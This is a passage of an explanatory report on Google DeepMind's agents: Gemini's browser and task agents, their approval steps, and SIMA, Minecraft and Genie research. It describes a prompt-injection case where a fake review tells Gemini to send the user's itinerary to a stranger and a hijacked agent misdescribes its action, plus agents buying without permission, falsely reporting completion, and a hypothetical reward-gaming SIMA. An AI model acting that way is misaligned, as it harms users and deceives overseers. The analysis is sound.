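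Gabriel and colleagues also argue that pleasing the user isn't enough. They consider four parties: the user, the developer, society and the assistant itself. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at another's expense. For example, Spark can choose which websites to visit for a task, and Google sells advertising. In a hypothetical case where Spark chose a hotel site because Google profited from the booking, it would be favouring its developer over its user. The user would find this hard to detect, because they might never learn about the hotels Spark passed over.

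An assistant can also harm other people by serving its user. If everyone's assistant reserved tables at three restaurants and cancelled two at the last minute, the diners would be happy but the restaurants would lose money. An assistant that books, buys and sends messages therefore needs some way to weigh its user's interests against other people's, which nobody expects of a simple tool like a kettle. Google could build in rules for this or leave the model to judge.

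Several researchers who worked on the 2024 study have since written about agents more generally. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, a 2025 *Nature* article that Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini wrote with James Evans, considers both how to make agents do what people intend and how people relate to them socially. Gabriel also worked with Kasirzadeh on the framework that grades agents on four dimensions. Tomašev and Franklin, who worked on the 2024 study too, co-wrote *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which recommends stricter limits on irreversible acts. Spark's approval steps fit that recommendation. But in his 2025 announcement, Hassabis said only that the ethics research "continues to inform" Google's work, and he didn't name a feature that it had changed.

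### How the assistant does on the five tests

The results depend on which part of the assistant someone is using. Google's help pages support roughly these answers for a Live conversation, a Spark task that the user starts, and a Spark schedule:

| Test | Live conversation | Spark task | Spark schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, one request at a time | The user, sometimes very broadly | The user, in advance |
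| Who chooses the steps? | Mostly the user, though Gemini can do small jobs in connected apps | Spark, which shows its plan and progress | Spark |
| Who starts the work? | The user | The user | A time or event that the user has chosen |
| Which actions need approval? | The user must connect an app before Gemini can use it | Certain actions, such as purchases, sending messages and submitting forms | The same ones, though the user may be away |
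| Can the user stop and undo it? | Yes, with some exceptions for undoing | The user can stop it, but often has to undo changes by hand | The user can pause it, but may be unable to stop it while offline |

Live passes most of the tests for a tool, and scheduled Spark tasks do worst on them. Spark's approval steps help, because it is supposed to ask before the actions likely to do the most harm. But Google promises only that Spark will ask before "certain actions", and warns that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. Google also advises people not to schedule sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may not be able to prevent a mistake.

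Stopping Spark can also take more than one click. If a user stops it from browsing the web in Chrome, Gemini tries to work out how to continue, and may abandon the task, move to a browser on Google's computers, or try a different method. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press another stop button in Spark itself.

Google describes active supervision as the most important protection when using Spark, and asks users to review its requests closely. But a schedule is appealing largely because nobody has to watch it. The traveller set one up so that she could sleep through a delay and wake to a new plan, and she saves much less effort if she has to supervise it.

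Google can reply that a standing instruction is still an instruction. An alarm clock set the night before rings while its owner is asleep, and it is obviously a tool. A Spark schedule that sends someone the AI news at eight each morning seems no different. The user chose the subject and the time, and it would be odd to say that Spark stopped following her direction because she didn't repeat the request each day. In the strict sense of "tool", a thing acts only when someone uses it, so setting it up in advance has to count as using it.

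That answer works well for narrow instructions and less well for broad ones. A user who tells Spark to manage a trip knows only roughly what it will do, whereas the owner of an alarm clock knows exactly what the clock will do. An airline's email may start Spark's work at three in the morning, and what it then proposes depends on how it interprets the user's calendar and what it remembers about her. She is still directing Spark, but much as she might direct a human assistant, by setting the aim and delegating choices that the user of a tool would make herself.

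Standing instructions can also outlast the reasons for them. If someone turns Spark off, her schedules pause, and if she turns it on again months later, they resume automatically, including any she has forgotten. Google could correctly say that she had once asked for those, but it would be harder to argue that she was still directing them.

Gemini has even less instruction from the user when it makes suggestions nobody requested. A user who leaves Proactive Gemini Actions on has allowed suggestions in general, but hasn't asked for any particular one. This matters less for now because the user still decides what to do. But Gemini can already book rides and reserve tables, so Google would only have to remove the user's approval step for it to act on its own suggestions.

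## How do Google's browser and computer agents act, and where does a person decide?

A browser agent uses ordinary websites by clicking, scrolling and typing. Google DeepMind launched its first, a research prototype called Project Mariner, in December 2024. Mariner ran on Gemini 2.0 and took instructions through a chat sidebar in the browser, according to the AI Agent Index, a database of agents at MIT. It could act only in the tab the user had open, so the user could easily watch it. By May 2025, Google had turned Mariner into a system of agents that could handle ten tasks at once, including bookings and purchases. A user can't closely watch ten tasks at once, so their control came to depend more on when the agents stopped to ask them.

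Over the next year, Google spread the technology across several products. In October 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that outside developers could build into their own browser agents. It added Gemini Agent to the Gemini app in November, and in January 2026 it released auto browse, which works in the user's own copy of Chrome. Google closed Mariner in May 2026, and Android Authority (2026) reported that many of its features were moving into Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, which developers use to access Google's models.

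Gemini Spark, the assistant's background agent, arrived the same month and gained access to Chrome in July. Google renamed it Tasks in October, according to Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. On 17 November, Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that Tasks was now free in six countries. Woodward runs the Gemini app, and the countries are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Google says the change reaches hundreds of millions of people. Auto browse continues alongside it, and came to paying subscribers in India in October, as reported by Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

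### How an agent books a table

Suppose the traveller from Chicago wants dinner with three colleagues during her week in Tokyo. In Chrome, she asks Gemini to book a table for four near her hotel on Thursday evening. Gemini replies with a plan, which she can check before she clicks "Start Task". After she clicks, Gemini begins a loop that it may repeat dozens of times.

In each round, the software sends the model her request, a screenshot of the browser and a record of recent actions. The model interprets the page and proposes the next action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing a district's name into a search box, or scrolling down. The software carries out that action and takes a new screenshot to show the model what has changed. If a click opened a calendar, the model might next propose clicking on Thursday. The loop ends when the model determines that the task is finished, when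 the traveller stops it, or when it reaches a step she has to do herself.

Auto browse clicks on pages from the user's computer, while the model runs on Google's servers, 9to5Google (2026) explained at launch. The agent's interactions with each page therefore go to Google for processing, according to TechSpot. The tab glows while Gemini uses it, and a side panel lists each step. Tasks can also use a remote browser on Google's computers.

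Because the agent works from screenshots, it can use a site whose owner has made no arrangement with Google, but every click depends on reading the page correctly. Google has built more direct connections for some common jobs. In July it began connecting Spark to OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). A direct connection should remove much of the clicking, though the agent may still have to pick the restaurant.

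The traveller's request left a lot open, and the agent has to settle most of it along the way:

| What the agent does | What it chooses without instruction |
|---|---|
| Opens a booking site | Which site to use |
| Searches near the hotel | Whether "near" means five minutes on foot or twenty by train |
| Opens one restaurant out of 30 | How to weigh price, food and reviews |
| Selects a time | Whether "evening" means 6:30 or 8:30 |
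| Selects a table | Whether four colleagues would mind sitting in a row at the counter |
| Fills in the form | Which of her email addresses and phone numbers to give |
| Continues to the deposit page | Whether a restaurant that keeps the deposit after a late cancellation is still worth booking |

A human assistant would make the same choices, and the traveller could have settled some of them with a longer request, though few people would think to mention the counter. The choice of site matters because a restaurant that takes bookings only by telephone may never appear in the results. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may also share the user's personal information with the sites it chooses.

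An agent can also give the user options to choose from. When Google demonstrated auto browse to journalists, Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, had it plan a family holiday. According to Techlicious, it found the dates of her children's spring break in her Gmail, searched for safari packages and lodging, and presented options for her to review before any purchase. If the traveller asked for three suggestions in the same way, she would choose the restaurant herself, but the agent would interrupt her once more.

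### What the test scores measure

Benchmarks for browser agents mostly record whether the agent completed the task. WebVoyager has more than 600 tasks on 15 popular websites, such as finding a recipe or a flight that meets certain conditions. Mariner scored 83.5% on it in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 88.9% in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored only about 69% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on well over 100 sites, and about the same on AndroidWorld, which tests agents in phone apps.

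These scores can't show how often Tasks would book the traveller's dinner correctly, because it runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is much newer than either model tested. The gap between the two web tests still shows how much a score depends on the choice of sites and tasks. An agent that did well on 15 famous websites could easily struggle with a small restaurant's own booking page.

None of the three tests measures whether the agent asks for approval at the right times. An agent that paid a large deposit without asking could get full marks for completing the booking, while one that stopped to check might appear to have failed. A high score is therefore a reason to trust an agent's ability to operate an interface, but only weak evidence about whether it leaves the right decisions to its user.

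### Which steps need the user's consent

In the August 2026 version of its rules for auto browse, Google divides the sensitive steps between three procedures. For some, Gemini asks the user to confirm and then acts. For others, it asks the user to take over the browser and do the step in person. Signing in with a saved password needs a separate permission. Applied to the dinner, the rules look like this:

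| Step | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Starting the task | She reviews the plan and confirms |
| Signing in to the booking site | She gives permission to use her saved password |
| Accepting the site's terms | Gemini may ask her to take over |
| Paying a deposit | Gemini may ask her to take over |
| Submitting the booking form | She confirms |
| Adding the dinner to her calendar | She confirms |
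| Emailing her colleagues | She confirms |

One dinner could therefore involve seven interruptions, none of them specifically about which restaurant to choose. She would probably see the restaurant's name when Gemini asked her to confirm the form, after the agent had rejected the other 29. Google's rules focus on steps that commit the user to something or reveal something about her. This is sensible because a bad search result does no harm until somebody acts on it, but it also means that she can veto the agent's choice without having helped make it.

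The rules are also looser than they look in the table. Google says that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation and "may ask" the user to take over. Google also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, put the wrong quantity in a basket, or report that it has finished when it hasn't. The user is responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases, so the traveller could be responsible for a deposit she never agreed to pay. People are usually responsible for what they do with a tool too, but they have normally chosen the action themselves.

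Users can give some consent in advance. When they allow Gemini to sign in to a site, Chrome adds the site to a list, and they can remove it later. Google's password manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini. Users also need to connect Chrome to Spark only once on each device, although Google says Spark will still ask before every task that involves browsing. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini Agent users can confirm or decline each item in a plan, or approve them together by tapping "Confirm all".

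When the user is at her computer, she can easily take over by clicking "Take over task", doing what she wants in the tab, and clicking "Give back task" when she is done. If Spark is using the remote browser, she first has to open that browser from the task's page. A sign-in page can stop the remote browser until she deals with it, so if Gemini reaches one while she is on the plane to Tokyo, work on the dinner has to wait. In July, Google added more detail to the notifications Spark sends when it needs something from the user, which should help her judge how urgent a request is.

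### How the rules have changed

When auto browse launched in January 2026, users had to press "buy" themselves, as well as "post" on social media, according to 9to5Google. Google's *The new era of browsing* described a slightly less strict rule, under which the agent would either ask for confirmation or prompt the user to complete such steps. In July, Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* announced that Spark could use saved passwords and start booking a flight, but would still hand the task back to the user for payment.

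By November, Tasks could also make payments. It uses the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents that replaces the card number with a digital token. Woodward had Gemini buy a USB-C charger this way. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini compared several chargers, asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before it clicks "Buy", and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand. Steele reports that Gemini also needs approval before giving out payment or private account information.

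With this, the traveller could approve a payment that Gemini makes instead of typing in her card number. She would still decide whether the money leaves her account, provided the safeguard works, but she would no longer have to visit the payment page. Typing in a card number is slow enough to give people a few seconds to notice a wrong date, and pressing a confirmation button is much quicker.

Google still requires approval at other points too. In April, its list of auto browse actions that needed confirmation began with sending communications. By August, the list began with starting a task. On phones, Gemini can operate food and ride apps inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the final order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*). Google has let its agents do more of each job while still asking people to approve the start and the most consequential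 steps.

Telephone calls don't fit this arrangement very well. Tasks can now call American businesses for its user, in all but five states. Woodward asked it to call the two nearest dealerships and get an early Friday service appointment for the family's minivan. Gemini called both at once, disclosed that it was an AI, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in Woodward's calendar in under five minutes. The person who answers expects an immediate reply, so an agent that had to wait for its user to look at a phone might lose the appointment. The original request may therefore have to serve as the approval. That works for a minivan service that Woodward could presumably cancel, but it would be riskier if a restaurant wanted a card number over the phone.

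Businesses can also limit how much an agent does. They can opt out of Gemini's calls, and Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping assistant and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on outside agents. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, adds that Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user. A person may therefore have to make a booking by hand because the airline requires it, even when both Google and the user would have let the agent finish.

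### Small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the chance of finishing n steps without an error is pⁿ. That chance falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

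An agent that gets 98 out of 100 clicks right would complete a 50-step booking without error only about a third of the time. The same arithmetic makes benchmark scores less impressive. If a WebVoyager task took ten steps on average, a score of 88.9% would correspond to about 98.8% success at each step, and the same agent would complete a 50-step task only about 56% of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can correct themselves. If the agent opens the wrong restaurant's page, the next screenshot may show the wrong name, and the agent can go back. Suppose it makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Its success rate per step is then effectively 99.8%, and it finishes 50 steps correctly about 90% of the time. But some errors look fine on the screen. If the agent books the Thursday after the one she meant, every later page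 will show a normal booking, and nothing will prompt the agent to go back.

Approval steps are meant to catch errors like that one, and how well they work depends on what they show. If five of the 50 steps need approval, and the traveller spots every error in those five but can't see the other 45, the chance of an error-free booking rises only from 36% to 40%. One check at the end could do far better if it showed the restaurant, date, time, number of people, deposit and cancellation deadline. The traveller could then catch a wrong Thursday even if the agent had chosen it 30 steps earlier.

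Asking the user to approve every step would catch more problems, but the agent would then save her little time. If she spent five seconds on each of 50 proposed actions, she would need more than four minutes, which is long enough for many people to book a table themselves. The August rules allowed subscribers to Google's most expensive tier up to 200 auto browse tasks a day. Someone who used all 200 and spent a minute reading the agent's plan for each would need over three hours, not counting the later confirmations.

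### Approving without reading

Google relies on users to supervise its agents, but users have little reason to supervise a reliable one. At 99.9% success per step, about 19 out of 20 of the traveller's 50-step bookings would contain no errors. After a month of correct bookings, she would probably start to confirm them at a glance, and she would usually be right to. But a booking for the wrong Thursday would look just like the others, so she could easily miss it. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve everything unread, and this problem is likely to become more serious as agents improve, even though mistakes become rarer.

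"Confirm all" makes this even easier. The option is reasonable for a plan to rename some files, but a plan for the dinner might include both a calendar entry, which she can delete, and an email to three colleagues, which she can't take back. Seven separate requests would give her a chance to treat these actions differently, but might also train her to click through all seven. Which is worse probably depends on how often she uses the agent.

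Approval is weaker still against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or an email. A fake restaurant review could contain hidden instructions for Gemini to send the traveller's itinerary to a stranger. Google restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task, which should block many such attempts, and a confirmation request might catch others. But if the agent writes the description of the action in that request, an agent that has accepted the hidden instructions may describe the action falsely, and the traveller could approve the wrong thing even after reading the request carefully.

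A spending cap of $200 would stop the agent from paying a $900 deposit, but it would allow any bad purchase below $200. The payments protocol creates a record that can show what information each party received, which helps in a dispute. But according to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

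Approval works well in one example from Google's instructions for Gemini Agent. The user asks the agent to fill in an order for her usual iced latte from the closest drive-through, so that she only has to confirm it. She knows what should be in the order and can check it in a second or two. The Tokyo dinner is harder to check because she has never heard of the restaurant. She can confirm that the booking is for four people on the right Thursday, but she would have to look through the other restaurants herself to know whether the agent chose well.

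## How do SIMA agents learn to act in virtual worlds?

Google DeepMind also trains agents in video games, where a mistake does much less harm than a bad booking. Its main game-playing agent is SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). A player gives SIMA instructions in ordinary language, and SIMA carries them out by pressing keys and moving a mouse. The only information it gets from the game is the picture on the screen, so researchers can try it in a new game without adapting the agent or the game.

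DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, such as AlphaGo, always tried to win, but SIMA's goal changes with each instruction. If a player asks for raspberries, SIMA should collect them, even when building a shelter would do more to keep its character alive.

### Copying human players

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first SIMA in March 2024. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained it on recordings of people in more than ten virtual environments. These included commercial games such as No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets, and Valheim, a Viking survival game. Some played freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. From these recordings, SIMA learned to predict what a person would do with the keyboard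 and mouse, given the picture on the screen and the instruction.

An agent that copies people can learn to do the obvious thing and ignore the instruction. If the screen shows a knife, a chopping board and a carrot, it might cut the carrot whatever the player asked for. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore tested several instructions from the same starting point, and sometimes interrupted SIMA with a new goal to see whether it would switch. They also used a formula to strengthen the effect of the instruction:

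π′ = π(image, instruction) + λ × [π(image, instruction) − π(image)]

Here π is the score SIMA gives each possible action, first with the instruction and then without it, and λ is the extra weight given to the difference between the two scores. Suppose the player says "go to the door". Reaching for the knife scores 3 with or without the instruction, while walking to the door scores 2 with it and 1 without it. If λ is 0, SIMA reaches for the knife. If λ is 2, the door's score rises to 4 and the knife's stays at 3, so SIMA walks to the door.

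The first SIMA mostly handled tasks that take less than about ten seconds, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. The researchers tested it on nearly 1,500 tasks. *One Agent, Many Environments* reports that SIMA succeeded 34% of the time in No Man's Sky, compared with 60% for the people whose play had supplied the training data. It could do little in games it had never seen. In later tests on ASKA, a Viking survival game, it could generally manage only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it.

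### Adding Gemini

SIMA 2 followed in November 2025. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast version of Gemini, because an agent in a live game has to respond quickly. They report in *SIMA 2* that ordinary Gemini models played very badly, with Flash-Lite completing 3.2% of the tasks across the ten training environments and the more capable Gemini Pro only 7.0%. Gemini's earlier training had covered a lot about campfires, for example, but not how to walk a character over to one.

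Most of the new training data again came from people playing games. Recordings of play don't include the player's thoughts, so the team chose a fairly small number of good examples and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to them. The added text had to match what the player could see and do at that moment. Some examples also included moments when the right action was to do nothing, so that SIMA 2 would learn to stay still after finishing a task.

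The team then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each task had a starting point in a game, an instruction, and a program to check whether the agent had succeeded. Contractors supplied most of the tasks by exploring the games and suggesting things a player could do from a given point. The team removed any that a person couldn't finish in time.

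The training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model, by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. Bolton and colleagues call these losses modest, but the drop in science seems larger than that. The losses matter little to someone who wants help building a shelter, and SIMA 2 kept enough of Gemini's knowledge to understand requests that the first SIMA couldn't.

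A player can tell SIMA 2 to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato. SIMA 2 works out in its written reasoning that this means the red house, tells the player, and walks there. In No Man's Sky, a user asked it to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of. It went up to one, read the text that appeared on the screen, and reported that the objects seemed to be plants containing carbon. It can also follow a sketch drawn on the screen, understand emojis, and ask a question when a request is unclear.

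Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) calls the agent an "interactive gaming companion" and reports that using it feels "more like collaborating with a companion" than giving commands. So Google DeepMind did not describe the agent only as a tool, at least in this announcement. But the player still decides what the two of them do, and that matters more for control than whether SIMA is pleasant to talk to.

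Bolton and colleagues also used Gemini Pro to generate instructions for SIMA 2. At intervals, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, selected the next step and output it in words. Together, the two models followed a diagram for building a campfire, which involved gathering wood and stone, finding the right menu and placing the fire. A person had supplied the diagram, but Gemini Pro turned it into individual instructions, so an agent can follow instructions faithfully even when no person wrote them.

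### How well SIMA 2 plays

The team measured success in three ways. In its own research environments, it could check directly whether SIMA had completed a task, such as lifting a cube. In commercial games, it used software to detect messages on the screen, and where that wouldn't work, five people watched a video of each attempt. In some tests, SIMA 2 also failed if it did too much after finishing the task. This requirement is useful because an agent that wanders off after collecting the wood is harder to direct.

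SIMA 2 completed 65% of the tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This is a strong result given that the people had experience with the games, although some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time because of a slow connection or a moment's inattention. SIMA 2 was close to human players at handling objects but further behind in combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for instance, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it runs.

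Results in unseen games are better evidence of whether SIMA 2 has learned general skills. Bolton and colleagues tested it in ASKA and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, a game about mining, building and fighting in a world made of blocks. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds, while the first SIMA managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, but ASKA had been on sale only since June 2024, so success there is less likely to come from text about the game.

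People who had never played these games also found them hard. On a selection of the tasks, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player. However, people learned how a game worked within two or three tasks, so the researchers counted only their first attempts. SIMA 2 has a short memory and would need more training to improve in the same way.

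### Practising without human examples

The team's answer was to let SIMA 2 practise. The process uses three Gemini-based models, one to set tasks, one to play and one to score the attempts. Take a task from ASKA, putting out a campfire, which SIMA 2 had to learn:

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the game and proposes something SIMA 2 could probably do from there, such as "extinguish the campfire".
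2. SIMA 2 tries, and the software records a video of the attempt.
3. The scoring model watches the video and gives a mark from 0 to 100. It considers whether the fire is out and whether SIMA 2 did anything unnecessary along the way. A mark of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its mark go into a store of experience, and SIMA 2 trains on that store. The task setter can also see which skills are weak and set more practice in those.

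The cycle then starts again with the improved agent. Bolton and colleagues first tried this cycle on a fixed list of ASKA tasks, so that they could measure improvement without changing the difficulty. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 points on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

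That comparison has a weakness, because the same model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. SIMA 2 might have learned partly to produce videos that this model scores highly. A second experiment gives better evidence. The team let the task setter choose the tasks and prompted it to focus on skills that help a player advance in the game. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu, so the task setter gave it extra practice until it could use the menu. Researchers then tested the improved agent with their own instructions. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, which would be hard to do just by exploiting lenient scoring.

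SIMA 2 also practised in scenes of towns and cities generated by Genie 3, and afterwards did better on most tasks in natural scenes. In every case, people stopped supplying some things and went on supplying others:

| What the agent needs | First stages of training | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of play | Mostly recordings of people | SIMA 2's own attempts |
| Tasks | Mostly suggested by people | Chosen by Gemini, with guidance from researchers |
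| Marks | Programs that check for success | Gemini, using a scoring guide that researchers tuned to match people's preferences |
| A game to play in | Chosen by researchers | Chosen by researchers |

Google DeepMind describes SIMA 2's later improvement as independent of human demonstrations and intervention, which is true of the individual attempts. Nobody had to show the agent how to put out a fire or grade its efforts. But it could start practising in ASKA only because it had already learned from people in other games, and researchers set much of the goal by deciding what counted as good play.

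### What came after SIMA 2

There is no SIMA 3 so far, and the menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page still presents SIMA 2 as the current agent. When Google DeepMind launched SIMA 2, it gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) suggests that general game agents could become companions for players, control characters that adapt to what players do, and test games for faults before release.

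They also described a partnership with the maker of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people trade, form alliances and fight in one shared universe. Google DeepMind wants agents that can keep learning there, remember what happened long ago, and plan over weeks or even years. SIMA 2 is far from doing this. Bolton and colleagues report that it struggles with very long tasks. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, away from its players.

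Other Gemini agents have already pursued a long-term goal in a game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents divided up the work, talked through the game's chat and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The researchers could pause or stop the run at any time but never needed to.

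The agents, which were not a new version of SIMA, controlled their characters through a software library made for Minecraft bots, whereas SIMA has to find the right keys and mouse movements itself. But the experiment shows how much an agent can be left to decide after one short instruction. Once the researchers had chosen the dragon as the goal, the agents made all the other decisions for more than a day, including who would gather food and who would look for the fortress.

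### From games to a car factory

Google DeepMind says its aims for this work extend beyond games. It called SIMA 2 a significant step towards AGI and said that skills such as navigation and tool use are building blocks for assistants in the physical world. Agents can learn these skills cheaply and safely in games because, as Abi Raad and colleagues put it, "we can just restart the game" if an agent crashes a spaceship.

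The company's robots use a similar design. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced two robot models. One plans a job and gives the other an instruction in ordinary language for each step, much as Gemini Pro tells SIMA 2 how to build a campfire. Like SIMA 2, the robot models that carry out the steps take in images and language and produce actions. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) extended control from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body and enabled robots to work as a team.

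*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest Gemini Robotics model on 10 November 2026. *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026) reports that the model can handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) reports that its success rates are 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, but that the public can't use it yet.

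Google DeepMind had already tried its AI in two Mercedes-Benz factories, at Sindelfingen in Germany and Kecskemét in Hungary. The trials used Apollo 2 humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik. The robots picked metal brackets out of containers and arranged them in trays, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

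This is impressive for a humanoid on a working production line, though a factory would probably want fewer mistakes. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot would fill a tray of 20 without an error only about 44% of the time. The figure also isn't comparable to SIMA 2's 65%, because the robots repeated one kind of job while SIMA 2 faced a large range of tasks in many games.

The trial also doesn't show that playing games helped. Bolton and colleagues hope that skills from virtual worlds will carry over to robots, and SIMA 2's success in Genie 3's realistic scenes makes this more plausible. But those tests mostly involved navigating to something, and SIMA 2 was still using a keyboard and mouse. It can't learn the sense of weight and force needed to grip a metal bracket that way.

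In the factory, the robot is fairly close to a tool, although it looks like a person. It puts brackets in trays because Mercedes-Benz needs them there. It chooses its own movements, but so does a robot vacuum cleaner. The main difference from SIMA is that if the robot damages a part or hits someone, nobody can undo it by reloading a saved game.

### Whose goals does SIMA pursue?

SIMA 2 gives different answers to the five tests when it plays with a person and when it practises:

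| Test | Playing with a person | Practising |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The player | A Gemini model, within limits set by researchers |
| Who chooses the steps? | SIMA 2 | SIMA 2 |
| Who starts the work? | The player | Researchers, who start a whole series of tasks at once |
| Which actions need approval? | None, though SIMA 2 may ask about an unclear request | None |
| Can a person stop it and undo the result? | Usually, by stopping the agent and reloading the game | Yes, by ending the training and going back to an earlier version |

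During play, SIMA 2 closely fits the claim that people choose the goals. It lacks approval steps, but these matter little in a single-player game that the player can reload. In practice sessions, people don't choose the individual goals, and in its announcement DeepMind looks forward to agents that learn "with minimal human intervention". This seems to conflict with Hassabis's picture of people deciding what AI works on.

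Google could reply that choosing practice tasks is a way of training an agent and doesn't make the agent independent. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and nobody thought it had started to choose its own goals. The case for SIMA 2 is stronger in one respect, because a separate model chooses its practice tasks, following a prompt that researchers wrote. SIMA 2 tries to carry out the instructions it receives, just as it does with a player, and after practice it goes back to taking instructions from people.

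The reply works for SIMA 2 as Bolton and colleagues describe it, but it doesn't remove every concern about control. Practice shapes what an agent does later, and no person checks every task or score. Suppose the scoring model gave full marks whenever a campfire was out at the end of the video, even if rain had put it out. SIMA 2 might learn to wait beside fires for rain. It would then be pursuing something nobody had asked for, even though it hadn't chosen its own goal. Researchers could catch this by watching it play, but that gets harder as it learns more skills.

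The reply also assumes that training ends before people start using the agent. Google DeepMind's plans for EVE Online make that less certain, because they call for agents that keep learning in a changing world. Such an agent might practise while it works, and its practice could affect other people. It could learn to trade in the offline copy by making hundreds of terrible deals without harming anyone, but each of those deals would be with a real player if it learned in the live game. Moufarek and Bolton say the company would consider using agents in the live game only once their capabilities are mature.

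## What are the Genie world models for?

SIMA 2 practised in some scenes generated by Genie, Google DeepMind's family of world models. A user gives Genie a description or a picture, and it generates a scene that a person or an agent can move through. Most video games rely on a game engine, a program that applies the programmers' rules about how objects move and collide. Genie has no game engine. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder explains that the model simulates everything itself, so if a player bumps into a ball, the model has to predict that the ball will roll.

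Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model", because they trained theirs on images. For years afterwards, researchers usually needed recordings of every action as well as every picture to train one. Such recordings are scarce, but ordinary video is abundant online, and the first Genie showed that it could be enough.

### How a model learns a playable world from video

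Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (*Genie*, 2024) trained the first version on 30,000 hours of platform-game videos, in which a character runs and jumps through a two-dimensional world. They selected the videos from more than 200,000 hours of gaming footage on the internet. The videos showed what happened on the screen but not which buttons the players pressed. A model that only learned to continue these videos might produce a convincing clip, but nobody could play it because the model couldn't take instructions such as "jump".

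Genie solves this with three parts. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes, which are easier to predict than thousands of pixels. An action model infers what the player did between one frame and the next. A dynamics model predicts the codes for the next frame from the past frames and an action. The tokenizer then turns those codes back into a picture.

During training, the first half of the action model receives the past frames and the next one, and must summarize the change by choosing one of eight codes. The second half receives the past frames and the chosen code, and must reconstruct the next frame. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so the code is most useful if it carries whatever the second half couldn't predict from the past frames.

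Suppose a character is standing at the edge of a gap. The gap and the background will look almost the same in the next frame, so the second half can easily predict them. But it can't predict whether the character will jump, because that depends on the player. One of the eight codes therefore comes to mean "jump", even though nobody labelled it.

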